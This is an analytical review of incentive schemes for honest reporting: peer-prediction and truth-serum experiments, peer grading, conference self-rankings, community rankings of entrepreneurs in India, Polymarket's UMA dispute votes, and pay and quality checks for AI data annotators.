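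The result is encouraging because it comes from real students who had seen how the payment worked, and their accuracy could be checked against a known standard. It is also plausible that a payment for effort would matter more when there is more work to skip. But the evidence is thin. The p values were 0.026 against output agreement and 0.0497 against the flat bonus, and neither would pass a standard correction for making three comparisons. The researchers also changed the load after finding no effect. Rotating the groups should have evened out differences in ability, but it can't do so when only one quiz counts, because each payment then belongs to a single group. Participation was voluntary, so the more conscientious students may have been unevenly spread across the groups.

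Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) add in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that the trial cannot show whether the serum group worked harder or just reported more honestly. More effort seems the more likely explanation for the gap between the serum and flat-bonus groups, since students in the flat-bonus group had nothing to gain by misreporting.

The rule also depends on the self-predicting condition. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite Shnayder and Parkes, who analyzed online-course data and found that this condition is likely to fail in peer assessment, especially when the grading scale is long. The EPFL students chose from only three or four options.

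### Graders who compete

Unlike the EPFL students, graders can gain by marking others down when a teacher grades on a curve or a conference has a limited number of places. *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) proposes a rule for such settings. The instructor grades a few papers and mixes them in with the others so students can't tell which they are. Comparing a student's grades with the instructor's on these papers shows how harsh the student is on average and how erratic.

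The organiser then corrects the student's other grades. If the student marked the instructor's papers one point too low on average, the organiser adds a point to each of them. Grades from more consistent graders count for more in the final grade, and each student earns a bonus based on how much their grades improved its accuracy. Because of the correction, a student who marks everyone too low by the same amount neither hurts a rival nor reduces their own bonus.

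*Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2024) reports the experiment in full. It took place in the weekly laboratory sessions of an Indian programming course. In one session, 42 students used the new rule. In the other, 27 students used a simpler method common in large online courses, in which the final grade is the median of the peers' grades and grading itself earns nothing. Students in both sessions were paid by their rank in total score, from 650 rupees for the top quarter to 50 for the bottom quarter. In each of three rounds, students graded five classmates and then saw how classmates had graded them.

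In the first two rounds, grades were on average within 2 per cent of the true ones. In the third, students marked one another down by about 16 per cent of the available marks, almost equally under both rules. They may have been taking a last chance to get ahead without consequences or retaliating for earlier low grades, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The final grades were nevertheless more accurate under the new rule. The median gave 4 of the 27 students one mark out of two when they deserved both. The new rule made one error among 42 students, giving half a mark too many. To find out why, Chakraborty and colleagues subtracted each grader's estimated harshness from the grades in the median session, and this correction alone removed all the errors.

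So the checks helped by making it possible to correct the grades. The bonus did not make students grade more honestly, and there is no sign that it increased effort, though this was a poor test of effort because the students were supervised and had little chance to slack. The students under the new rule also seem not to have realised that harsh grading was pointless, or not to have cared.

### Agreeing without reading

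Harsh graders have at least looked at the work. Gao and colleagues raised a harder problem, which is that graders can agree by judging only length or neatness. A small example shows how well this can pay, even under a rule that uses several tasks.

Suppose half the essays are good, and a careful reader judges four in five correctly. Half are long, but length is unrelated to quality. Reading an essay takes effort that the grader values at 6 cents. If a teaching assistant checks the essay, the grader earns a dollar for matching the assistant's grade, minus the 50 cents a guess would earn on average. If nobody checks it, the grader gets either a fixed sum or the payment for several tasks, which rewards matching a peer more often than chance.

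| Average pay per essay, before the cost of reading | Assistant checks | Nobody checks, peer payment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads and is honest | $0.30 | $0.18 |
| Everyone grades by length | $0 | $0.50 |

Two honest graders agree on 68 per cent of essays, 18 points above chance. Graders who grade by length always agree, which is 50 points above chance, so they earn almost three times as much without reading the essays.

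If graders receive a fixed sum for each unchecked essay, their pay doesn't depend on what other graders do. Reading an essay raises a grader's expected pay by 30 cents times the chance of a check, so the gain matches the 6 cents at which the grader values the effort when the assistant checks 20 per cent of essays. With the peer payment, reading honestly must also pay better than having all graders go by length. If p is the chance of a check, honest readers earn 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.06, after subtracting the effort, and graders who go by length earn 0.50(1 − p). Honesty pays more only when the assistant checks more than about 61 per cent of essays.

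The organiser could instead check enough essays that a grader would read even when everyone else goes by length, which means checking 70 per cent of them. Larger rewards reduce the checking needed much more under the fixed-sum scheme than under the peer payment. If all the payments double, the fixed-sum scheme needs checks on only 10 per cent of essays, while the peer payment needs checks on at least 52 per cent however large the rewards are.

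Gao and colleagues' general proof in favour of the fixed-sum scheme follows the same reasoning. It applies to any peer payment under which graders would earn more by reporting the easy cue than by being honest if there were no checks and reading took no effort. For the rules that ask for predictions, including the robust truth serum, the proof also assumes a symmetric scoring rule. It does not cover Miller and colleagues' original method or Prelec's truth serum.

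However, the comparison requires honesty to be the best choice whatever others do, or at least the best-paid equilibrium. If the organiser only needs honesty to be *an* equilibrium, the peer payment in this example requires no checks, while the fixed-sum scheme still requires a checking rate of 20 per cent. A grader who expects the others to read earns 18 cents by reading too, for 6 cents' worth of effort, and would earn nothing on average by judging on length alone. Which scheme is cheaper therefore depends on whether real graders would drift towards grading by length.

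De Alfaro and colleagues doubt that students would collude in this way, because those whose work would suffer under an arbitrary scheme would never agree to it. They also report that nobody has seen such collusion in CrowdGrader. But students can skim without agreeing to. Each can decide privately that a long, tidy essay is probably good, and the result would look like ordinary careless grading. Real cues also tend to be partly informative, which makes skimming harder to deter. If length indicated the right grade 60 per cent of the time, the fixed-sum scheme in the example would need checks on 30 per cent of essays, and the peer payment would need them on 73 per cent.

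### Spot checks in real courses

De Alfaro and colleagues later let instructors grade some of the work in CrowdGrader. Students who had graded any of the same work as the instructor earned their reviewing mark by matching the instructor's grades, and the rest by matching their peers' grades. On 93 assignments before the change, 24.3 per cent of students gave full marks to everything they graded. On the 31 assignments where instructors used the option, 11.3 per cent did.

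This is a before-and-after comparison, and the instructors who chose to grade may also have run stricter courses or set harder homework. When instructors reviewed the top grades, their own grade was within 10 per cent of the peer's in only 73 per cent of cases, so more than a quarter of those grades were still clearly too generous. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that unjustified full marks "effectively ceased".

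The instructor's workload is modest in a small class. De Alfaro and colleagues consider a course in which reviewing counts for a quarter of the mark and each review takes five minutes. They calculate that each student then needs a 50% chance that the instructor will also grade something the student reviewed. In a class of 100, the instructor can achieve this by grading 13 pieces of work. The number grows with the class, so they also propose a hierarchy for very large courses, in which the instructor checks a few students, whose grades become the standard for checking others, and so on down. This keeps the instructor's workload constant, but a careless student near the top can spoil the standard for everyone below.

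Gao and colleagues report that a scheme with spot checks and a fixed reward worked well over three years of a large class. No classroom trial appears to have compared that scheme with peer prediction by randomly assigning students between them and using the same number of checks in both. The case for spot checks over peer prediction therefore rests on theory and on experience in courses without a proper comparison group. That case is strongest where graders can rely on easy cues and a trusted judge is cheap.

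Journals have no teaching assistants to check reviewers' answers, but they could sometimes check them in other ways. Lehmann gives the example of asking experts whether ten studies will replicate. As long as somebody might repeat at least one of the studies, the organiser can score the experts' forecasts against the result.

### Whether the pay matches the work

A payment rule can encourage honesty on average and still treat individuals unfairly. As Burrell and Schoenebeck put it, an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F is not the same as a B. They say a rule has *measurement integrity* if each participant's payment reliably measures the quality of their reports. In a course, the students who grade most accurately should get the highest marks for grading.

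Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this on simulated classes and on nearly 11,000 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. Each simulated class had 500 students, who each graded four pieces of work per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated students graded honestly but differed in generosity and effort. For both the simulated and the real grades, the researchers calculated what each student would have earned under various rules and compared it with how far the student's grades were from the true ones.

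Payments based on closeness to the average peer grade were among the best measures of quality. In the simulations, these payments tracked accuracy almost perfectly after enough assignments. Most of the rules from the peer-prediction literature, including the peer truth serum, did much worse. They need more reports than a course provides, and their payments vary a lot by chance. The real data were noisier but gave a similar ranking of the rules.

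Burrell and Schoenebeck then had one simulated student switch from honesty to another strategy and recorded how the student's rank in class changed. The rules that measured quality best were also the easiest to exploit. When pay depended on closeness to the average, students gained by reporting a grade halfway between their own impression and the usual class grade. When most classmates gave everyone 10 out of 10, a student also gained by doing the same, as in the CrowdGrader class.

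One approach did reasonably well on both counts. It uses a statistical model of how students grade to estimate each grader's generosity and reliability, then rewards pairs of graders whose grades on the same work are more closely related than the model would predict for different pieces of work. In its best version, switching to a dishonest strategy almost never raised the simulated student's average rank. But the method is so complex that few students could work out why they had earned a particular mark.

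The trade-off is a useful warning for anyone choosing a rule, but none of these students received the payments. The results show how payments relate to given reports and which lies would have raised them, but not which lies students would discover. The true grades at Northwestern also came partly from an algorithm that used the peer grades, which may make rules that pay for closeness to the average look better than they are. The simulations included no easy cues such as length. Including them would probably make every rule that relies on agreement look worse.

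In the EPFL trial, then, the peer truth serum may have made the group more accurate while giving individual students bonuses that only weakly reflected how well they had graded. A teacher might accept that for a few bonus points, but probably not for a large part of the course mark. Spot checks have a similar weakness, because when checks are rare and the stakes are high, a student's mark depends on which pieces of work the teacher happened to pick.

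### Authors who rank their own papers

Conference organisers can also ask authors to rank their own papers, since authors who submit several usually have some idea which is the best. In the *isotonic mechanism*, the organiser changes the reviewers' average scores as little as possible to make them fit each author's ranking. For example, if an author ranks one paper above another, but reviewers give the first 5 and the second 7, both scores become 6.

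Researchers tried this method at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 6,538 submissions. According to *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), 1,331 of the 4,505 authors with at least two papers supplied a ranking. The rankings appear not to have affected which papers the conference accepted. The researchers applied the method to the review scores only to analyze whether it made them more accurate.

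A paper has no true score, so the scores of confident reviewers served as a stand-in. The adjusted scores were closer to these than the original ones were. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), which covers 2,592 submissions, also found a statistically significant improvement, which was larger for authors with more papers. Authors evidently know something about their own work that a handful of reviewers miss. But confident reviewers can share mistakes, and the 30 per cent of eligible authors who took part may have been unusually willing to rank their papers honestly.

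It is less clear that authors would stay honest if acceptance depended on their rankings. The theory shows that honest ranking is best for the author only under certain conditions, and a simple cut-off can violate them. Suppose the conference accepts papers that score at least 6, and an author expects a strong paper to get 8 and a weak one 5. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and only the strong paper gets in. If the author ranks the weak paper first, both scores become their average, 6.5, and the conference accepts both.

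## Field evidence when participants have a stake in the outcome

Researchers who ranked their own papers for ICML had a stake in the result, but the conference did not act on their rankings. Paying for honesty is less likely to work when the answers decide who gets something valuable, because honesty must then be worth more to participants than what they could gain by lying. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tested this in Amravati, an Indian city of about 550,000 people, using cash grants and Witkowski and Parkes's robust truth serum.

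### Neighbours who rank one another

The researchers wanted to know whether neighbours can tell which small businesses would make good use of a grant. They recruited 1,345 entrepreneurs, including tailors, grocers and hairdressers, whose businesses had no permanent employees and at most $1,000 of capital. They put these entrepreneurs into 274 groups of about five people who lived close together. Group members knew one another well, and on average reported visiting a fellow member 22 times in the previous month.

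Each group came to a town hall, where the members sat behind privacy screens and ranked themselves and one another on household income, business profits, assets and other measures. They ordered the group from top to bottom and also said which fifth of the wider community each person belonged to.

The researchers compared these rankings with a survey that the entrepreneurs had answered before they knew about the ranking exercise. Surveyors checked that people owned the assets they listed, but income and profits were self-reported. An entrepreneur who exaggerated their profits to both neighbours and surveyors would therefore make the neighbours look better informed than they were.

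Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned the groups to three treatments, which they crossed to give eight combinations:

- Half of the groups heard that the person ranked highest on each question would get extra tickets in a lottery for a $100 grant. The others heard that their rankings were only for research.
- Half of the groups saw one another's rankings after each question, and knew beforehand that they would. The others ranked in private.
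- Half of the groups earned payments based on the robust truth serum. The others received a fixed sum.

A video told the paid groups that people who reported what they truly believed would earn 100 rupees more on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage, but it did not teach them the formula. They also had to predict one another's answers by dividing 20 coins among the possible ranks. Someone who put eight coins on first place for a neighbour expected 40 per cent of the group to rank that neighbour first. Because the formula handles only yes-or-no answers, the researchers treated each ranking of five people as 25 questions such as "Is this person the highest in the group?"

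### Less accurate rankings when a grant was at stake

The neighbours could predict who would earn higher returns on a grant. Grant recipients earned an average return of about 9.4 per cent a month, but those whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third for expected returns earned between 24 and 30 per cent. However, all groups gave this ranking before anyone mentioned extra lottery tickets, so the result does not show that neighbours will share what they know honestly when grants depend on it.

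Hussam and colleagues measured the accuracy of the rankings of income, profits and assets by how much a person's true position rose with their ranking. An accuracy of 0.24, for example, means people the group ranked ten percentile points higher were on average 2.4 points higher in reality. Zero would mean the rankings contained no information.

The group's average ranking of a member had an accuracy of 0.24 when nothing was at stake and 0.17 when a grant was at stake, a drop of 30 per cent that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Individual rankings became 34 per cent less accurate, which was statistically significant. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when participants could place everyone in the top fifth, although the researchers had hoped that ranking people would discourage lying, since moving one person up means moving another down.

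The stake was probably smaller than it sounded to participants. The researchers gave only one extra ticket per question, to keep the lottery as even as possible. In a group of five with one winner, an extra ticket raised a person's chance of winning from 20 to 20.8 per cent, which was worth about 48 rupees. But participants did not know how many tickets there would be, and may have imagined a much larger advantage. Organisers therefore cannot use the experiment to work out how large a payment must be to outweigh a given gain from lying.

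The extra tickets went to whoever the group ranked highest on income, profits or assets, so some participants may also have misreported to help a poorer neighbour.

### What the payments changed

The table shows the accuracy of the rankings under each combination of treatments, calculated from the estimates in the paper.

| | Ranking others, nothing at stake | Ranking others, grant at stake | Ranking oneself, nothing at stake | Ranking oneself, grant at stake |
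|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, no payment for honesty | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Public, no payment for honesty | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Private, payment for honesty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Public, payment for honesty | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

When a grant was at stake, payments more than doubled the accuracy of private rankings of other people, from 0.12 to 0.26. This is the main evidence that a peer-based payment can outweigh an outside interest, but it is imprecise. The margin of error for the increase runs from slightly below zero to about 0.30. In their online appendix, Hussam and colleagues combine the private and public groups and report that payments raised accuracy by 0.09, which is also not statistically significant.

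It is also unclear whether the payments worked by making people more honest. In private groups, they raised accuracy by 0.13 when nothing was at stake and by 0.14 when a grant was. Without payments, the prospect of a grant lowered accuracy in private groups only from 0.15 to 0.12, so there was little lying for the payments to correct. The payments may instead have made people more careful. The coin task may also have helped, since only the paid groups had to think about how others would rank each person.

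The combined figures fit the researchers' explanation better. Across private and public groups, payments had no effect when nothing was at stake and some effect when a grant was. But the result without stakes averages an improvement in private groups with a decline in public ones. The experiment had too few groups in each combination to settle the question.

Letting neighbours see the rankings more than doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, but made almost no difference when a grant was at stake. People whose neighbours will see their rankings may fear looking like liars, but they may also fear offending a friend who wants the money.

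Payments did not improve people's rankings of themselves. When a grant was at stake, people had more to gain from lying about themselves than about others, but payments also failed when there was no grant. People may have wanted to look successful, or believed that they were.

Hussam and colleagues also conclude that payments reduced favouritism. In private groups without payments, participants placed family members 0.39 points and close friends 0.20 points higher than other people on the five-point scale. Payments reduced these gaps by 0.13 and 0.15 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant. The reduction was clearest for close friends when nothing was at stake, where the gap fell from 0.34 points to 0.08.

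Participants favoured family members by 0.32 points when a grant was at stake and by 0.47 points when none was. If they had mainly wanted their relatives to win, favouritism should have been stronger with a grant at stake. Some of what looks like favouritism may be a sincere high opinion of people they know well.

Participants did not learn how the payment formula worked, so the researchers write that "we cannot be sure how their behavior would evolve" with experience. They take the results as evidence that moderate payments for honesty can improve accuracy, but not necessarily as evidence about the best way to pay. As in most of the truth-serum experiments, participants were responding to an assurance that honesty would earn them more. The method was cheap, at about 25 rupees per person per question.

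Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings. They found one coding error, in a comparison between the neighbours' rankings and facts a lender could observe, such as education and past profits. After correcting it, Hussam and colleagues concluded that such facts predict the return on a grant better than the rankings do, although using both still works best. The reproduction used the original data, so it cannot show whether the payments would work elsewhere.

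### Did honest answers earn the most?

The researchers felt they could promise that honesty would pay because of an earlier experiment with Indian farmers, which Roth and Rigol (2016) describe in *Paying for the Truth*. The farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, they lied to favour family and friends.

Some farmers earned more if their reports matched what the researchers later found to be true, and surveyors explained this rule in full. Others earned peer-based payments, and surveyors told them only that honesty would earn them the most. Both groups were more accurate than farmers without such payments, and Roth and Rigol found no significant difference between the two. Assuring people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula, therefore worked about as well as a simple payment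 tied to the facts, at least the first time people heard the assurance.

Roth and Rigol then checked whether the assurance was true. That depends on whether people's private signals change their expectations as the formula assumes. Few experiments have tested this directly. An appendix to a 2016 draft by Hussam and colleagues explains the calculation.

1. The researchers treated each respondent's ranking as their true opinion, and their prediction of other people's rankings as their true expectation.
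2. The payment also depends on what other people predict, but nobody had asked respondents what they expected those predictions to be. The researchers estimated this by assuming a common prior. They looked at what people who gave each ranking had predicted, and weighted these predictions by how common the respondent expected each ranking to be.
3. They calculated the average payment the respondent could expect for the ranking they gave, and for every other ranking they could have given.

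The ranking respondents gave paid the most in about 35 per cent of cases and the least in about 10 per cent. With five possible ranks, each figure would be about 20 per cent if honesty were unrelated to pay. Honest answers therefore did better than chance, but in roughly two out of three cases a different answer appeared to pay more.

The researchers suspected that their estimates were too rough, so they simulated respondents who met all the formula's assumptions, for whom honesty always paid best. They reduced the simulated data to the same few facts they had about real people and repeated the calculation. The results looked very similar to the real ones, so this method would produce a figure of about 35 per cent even if the theory held perfectly.

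On this basis, Roth and Rigol call the rule "empirically incentive compatible". That is too strong, because the simulation shows only that the data are compatible with the theory. If simulated people who broke the assumptions also produced a figure near 35 per cent, the test could not detect a failure. The researchers do not report such a simulation. The calculation also assumes a common prior, one of the assumptions most in doubt, and treats every answer as honest, including any lies. A better test would be to ask people directly what they expect others to predict, though many participants would find that question hard.

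### Bets that a vote decides

The sums in India were small. Much larger sums depend on holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who settle disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Software on a blockchain can pay out bets automatically, but it cannot detect whether an event has happened, so somebody has to report the outcome. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer. If others challenge it twice, UMA holders vote over about two days.

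UMA takes a small part of the tokens staked by those who vote against the majority and gives it to those who vote with the majority. This is output agreement, except that people with more tokens have more votes. The majority answer also decides who wins the bets, and voters may own some of those bets.

An example shows how these features interact. Suppose a voter will win $100,000 if the answer is "yes", knows that the true answer is "no", and expects to earn $50 more from the voting rewards by voting "no". If the voter has few tokens and a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result, lying is worth $10 on average, so honesty pays better. If the voter has enough tokens to change the result one time in ten, lying is worth $10,000. A payment that keeps voters with few tokens honest can therefore do almost nothing to deter those with many. If the lie wins, the liar also earns the reward for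 voting with the majority.

Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings study this kind of problem mathematically in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, with such voting systems in mind. They derive conditions under which peer-based payments can still produce honest reports when the combined result affects how much people gain by lying.

### Separating voting power from the payment rule

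Polymarket's disputes show both problems, which have different causes. A large token holder who had bet on the outcome could impose a false answer even if UMA paid every voter the same fee. Even with one vote per person and no bets, the payment rule could lead voters to follow the crowd.

Voting power seems to have been the main factor in a 2025 dispute over a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. About $7 million had gone into the market. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the market settled on "yes" although the two sides had not reached an agreement, and that one large holder of UMA tokens swayed the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

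In July 2025, traders argued over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, traders had exchanged $242 million in that market, while all UMA tokens were worth only $95 million. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. Still, small penalties in UMA tokens may not deter someone with a large bet from voting dishonestly. Whether the outfit counted as a suit was also a matter of judgement, so the disputed result does not prove that voters lied.

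A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest accounts usually cast more than half the votes in a UMA dispute. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the newspaper linked at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these voters had not changed any result. That may be true, since voters with a stake may still vote honestly or have too few votes to affect it.

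A dispute from June 2026 shows the payment rule more clearly. More than $60 million had changed hands in a market on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that traders then disagreed about whether the sale had to become public before the deadline. Polymarket posted a note that later confirmation did not count. While the dispute was open, a bet on "no" cost 89 cents for a possible dollar, so voters could also tell from the price which answer to expect.

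The vote upheld "no". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that, before the vote ended, one trader argued that voters had to follow Polymarket's rules even if they found the result ridiculous. A voter who privately thought the answer was "yes" had good reason to vote "no", because the note and the price both suggested that the majority would. The candy game and the coin experiment of Camera and colleagues show how readily people converge on an answer they expect others to give. But a voter could also have sincerely believed that Polymarket's note settled the question. Voting records can't distinguish these explanations because they contain only what people reported.

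The disputes also do not show how often the system fails. Polymarket said that only 0.21 per cent of its markets led to a UMA vote over the previous year, and these are likely to be the unclear cases. Such cases are becoming more common, however, with Bloomberg counting 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money.

An experiment could separate the two causes by giving everyone one vote and excluding people with bets. Some voters would earn a reward for agreeing with the majority and others would earn a fixed fee, and all would answer questions whose answers the experimenter already knew. If the voters paid for agreement made more mistakes than the others when a public cue suggested the wrong answer, the payment rule would be the cause.

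Other markets settle disputes without a vote. Kalshi, an American exchange, settles them itself under rules filed with a federal regulator, and Hyperliquid, a blockchain trading platform, uses a data source chosen in advance. Both approaches remove the reward for agreeing with the majority, but traders have to trust the exchange or the data source. Traders also still need to know how ambiguous terms will be interpreted, such as whether a sale in May counts if nobody hears of it until June.

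## Paying the people who label data for AI

Unlike some UMA voters, people who label data for AI rarely have a financial stake in the answer. Most are tempted to work carelessly rather than to lie. A typical annotator reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other workers give ratings, check facts or flag harmful text.

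Labelling tasks often have no answer key, so researchers have suggested paying labellers based on their peers' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and discusses the Bayesian truth serum and output agreement as ways to get honest feedback from them.

### Hourly pay and the risk of losing work

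Most published rates are hourly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Only 30 per cent of those surveyed earned anything while waiting for tasks. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a *Guardian* investigation of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's chatbot. Wages there started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters". The Nation (2025) reported that workers from staffing agencies were paid about two-thirds as much as their GlobalLogic colleagues.

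Experts can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. But rates vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed median advertised rates for legal, medical and financial experts of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another on 4 December 2026.

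AI companies publish little about how they check this work. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic reported in 2022 that it picked the most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company said mainly that outside platforms engage and manage the workers.

Academic teams give more detail. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated chatbot users, researchers paid about $20 an hour and accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98 per cent approval rate. They reviewed each batch, first with a chatbot and then by hand, and barred about 6 per cent of workers for inadequate answers. For *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), researchers set an entry test with a pass mark of nine out of ten, paid $5 for every 40 items, and had a second person relabel each item. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators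 earned $12 an hour and had to answer four test questions, chosen because earlier annotators had agreed strongly on them. Pay adjustments for quality can be small; *MRMR* (2025) reports one of about 10 per cent on a base rate of $7 an hour.

Annotators' pay differs slightly from the flat pay in the experiments because an annotator who fails a check can lose future work. If the check is agreement with other annotators, this is a form of output agreement with dismissal as the penalty. Pressure to agree can also come from colleagues. When two Google raters gave different ratings, they had to hold a "consensus meeting". One rater told the *Guardian* that the more domineering of the two would bully the other into changing their answer.

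Paying for care does little good if workers lack the time or the skill. One Google rater's time limit for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Poor recruitment can also cost more than a bonus. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" meant one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. That raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93. The same number from local students cost $69, and the students seemed at least as accurate.

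### A payment for comparisons

Payment rules that use several tasks assume that the tasks are alike and unrelated before anyone looks at them. Comparisons break this assumption, because someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably also prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this link. They assume, for example, that if 70 per cent of people prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C, then more than 80 per cent prefer A to C. They also assume that annotators have broadly similar tastes.

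Suppose one annotator compares answers A and B, while colleagues compare each of them with a third answer, C. The annotator gains a dollar if C beats the answer they rejected, and loses a dollar if C beats the answer they chose. An annotator who finds A better than B has reason to think that A is strong and B is weak. They should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, so honestly choosing A earns money on average, while choosing by coin toss earns nothing on average.

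Each annotator needs to compare only one pair. Chen and colleagues proved that annotators earn more when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy, except the one where everyone reports the opposite of their honest answer, which pays the same.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing sushi rankings from 249 people, none of whom had been answering for the reward. With their real rankings, more than 75 per cent of these people would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers had picked a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan, because the rule works less well when tastes differ.

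### Preferring the longer answer

Annotators can agree without judging quality, just as essay graders can agree by judging only length. Suppose that A is the best of three answers and also the shortest, that B is the worst and the longest, and that C is in the middle on both counts. One annotator compares A with B, and a second compares C with each of them. (Chen and colleagues use a different colleague for each comparison, but this doesn't change the average payment.)

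| | Two careful annotators | Two who prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, A or B | A | B |
| Second annotator, C or B | C | B |
| Second annotator, C or A | A | C |
| Does C beat the answer the first annotator rejected? | Yes, gain $1 | Yes, gain $1 |
| Does C beat the answer the first annotator chose? | No | No |
| First annotator's pay | $1 | $1 |

The two pairs disagree with each other on every comparison but earn the same. A pair's first annotator earns nothing when C is at the top or bottom of the order that pair is using. C is in the middle a third of the time, so the first annotator in each pair earns 33 cents on average.

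That is the best case for the careful pair, because it assumes they never disagree. Suppose careful annotators pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time when the two answers are adjacent in quality, and 90 per cent of the time when they are the best and worst of the three. The careful pair then average 20 cents, while the pair who go by length still average 33 cents without having to read the answers. If length is unrelated to quality, a careful annotator whose colleague goes by length earns nothing on average.

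This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only which answer annotators prefer and leaves out everything else they can see. A confident tone, a neat list or a polite opening could have the same effect as length. The harm is greater than in a classroom, because a reward model trained on these choices would learn to favour long answers, and the chatbot would learn to write them.

### Asking the same question twice

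A company can also compare annotators with an expert, or with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. It studies how many comparisons a company must check to tell a careful annotator from a careless one.

Honest people differ, which makes it hard to identify careful annotators by checking their answers against an expert's. If 90 per cent of people prefer one answer, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an annotator who tosses a coin. If only 60 per cent prefer it, the careful pair agree 52 per cent of the time, and a company would need several thousand checks to distinguish that reliably from coin-tossing. On three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed between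 100 and 500 checked comparisons per annotator. A company that pays for so many expert judgements might as well have the experts label the data.

They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice. A careful person should usually give the same answer both times, whatever their taste, while someone answering at random does so half the time. In their calculations, this method usually needed fewer checks than using an expert, especially when opinion was nearly evenly split.

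But the method detects only random carelessness. An annotator can be perfectly consistent by always picking the longer answer or by remembering their earlier choices. The evidence comes from theory and existing data, not from annotators whose pay depended on their consistency.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of linking pay to such checks. Annotators offered a single bonus for passing a test can ease off until they are just likely enough to pass, whereas pay that rises steadily with the score rewards any extra care. In their model, doubling the number of checks eventually halves the loss from imperfect monitoring when pay rises steadily, but reduces it by only about 30 per cent with a single bonus.

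Peer-based rules have a similar problem with bonuses, because most guarantee only that honesty gives the best average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a rule called enforced agreement for questions with two possible answers. The paper proves that if the other annotators are honest, honesty gives at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. Honesty should then also be the best way to earn a bonus.

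### Golden questions

Only one of these proposals was tested on paid annotators, and it relies on known answers rather than on peers. *Golden questions* are items with known answers that a company hides among ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these items should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them cheaply, they use a reward model and select the comparisons for which its predictions are most certain. For the most certain tenth of comparisons, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90 per cent of the time on most of the six datasets they checked.

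They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half their basic pay. The tests were golden questions for 45 people. The other 45 saw the same comparisons with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, a check used in many online surveys.

| Accuracy on the other seven comparisons | Passed both tests | Failed at least one |
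|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tests with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

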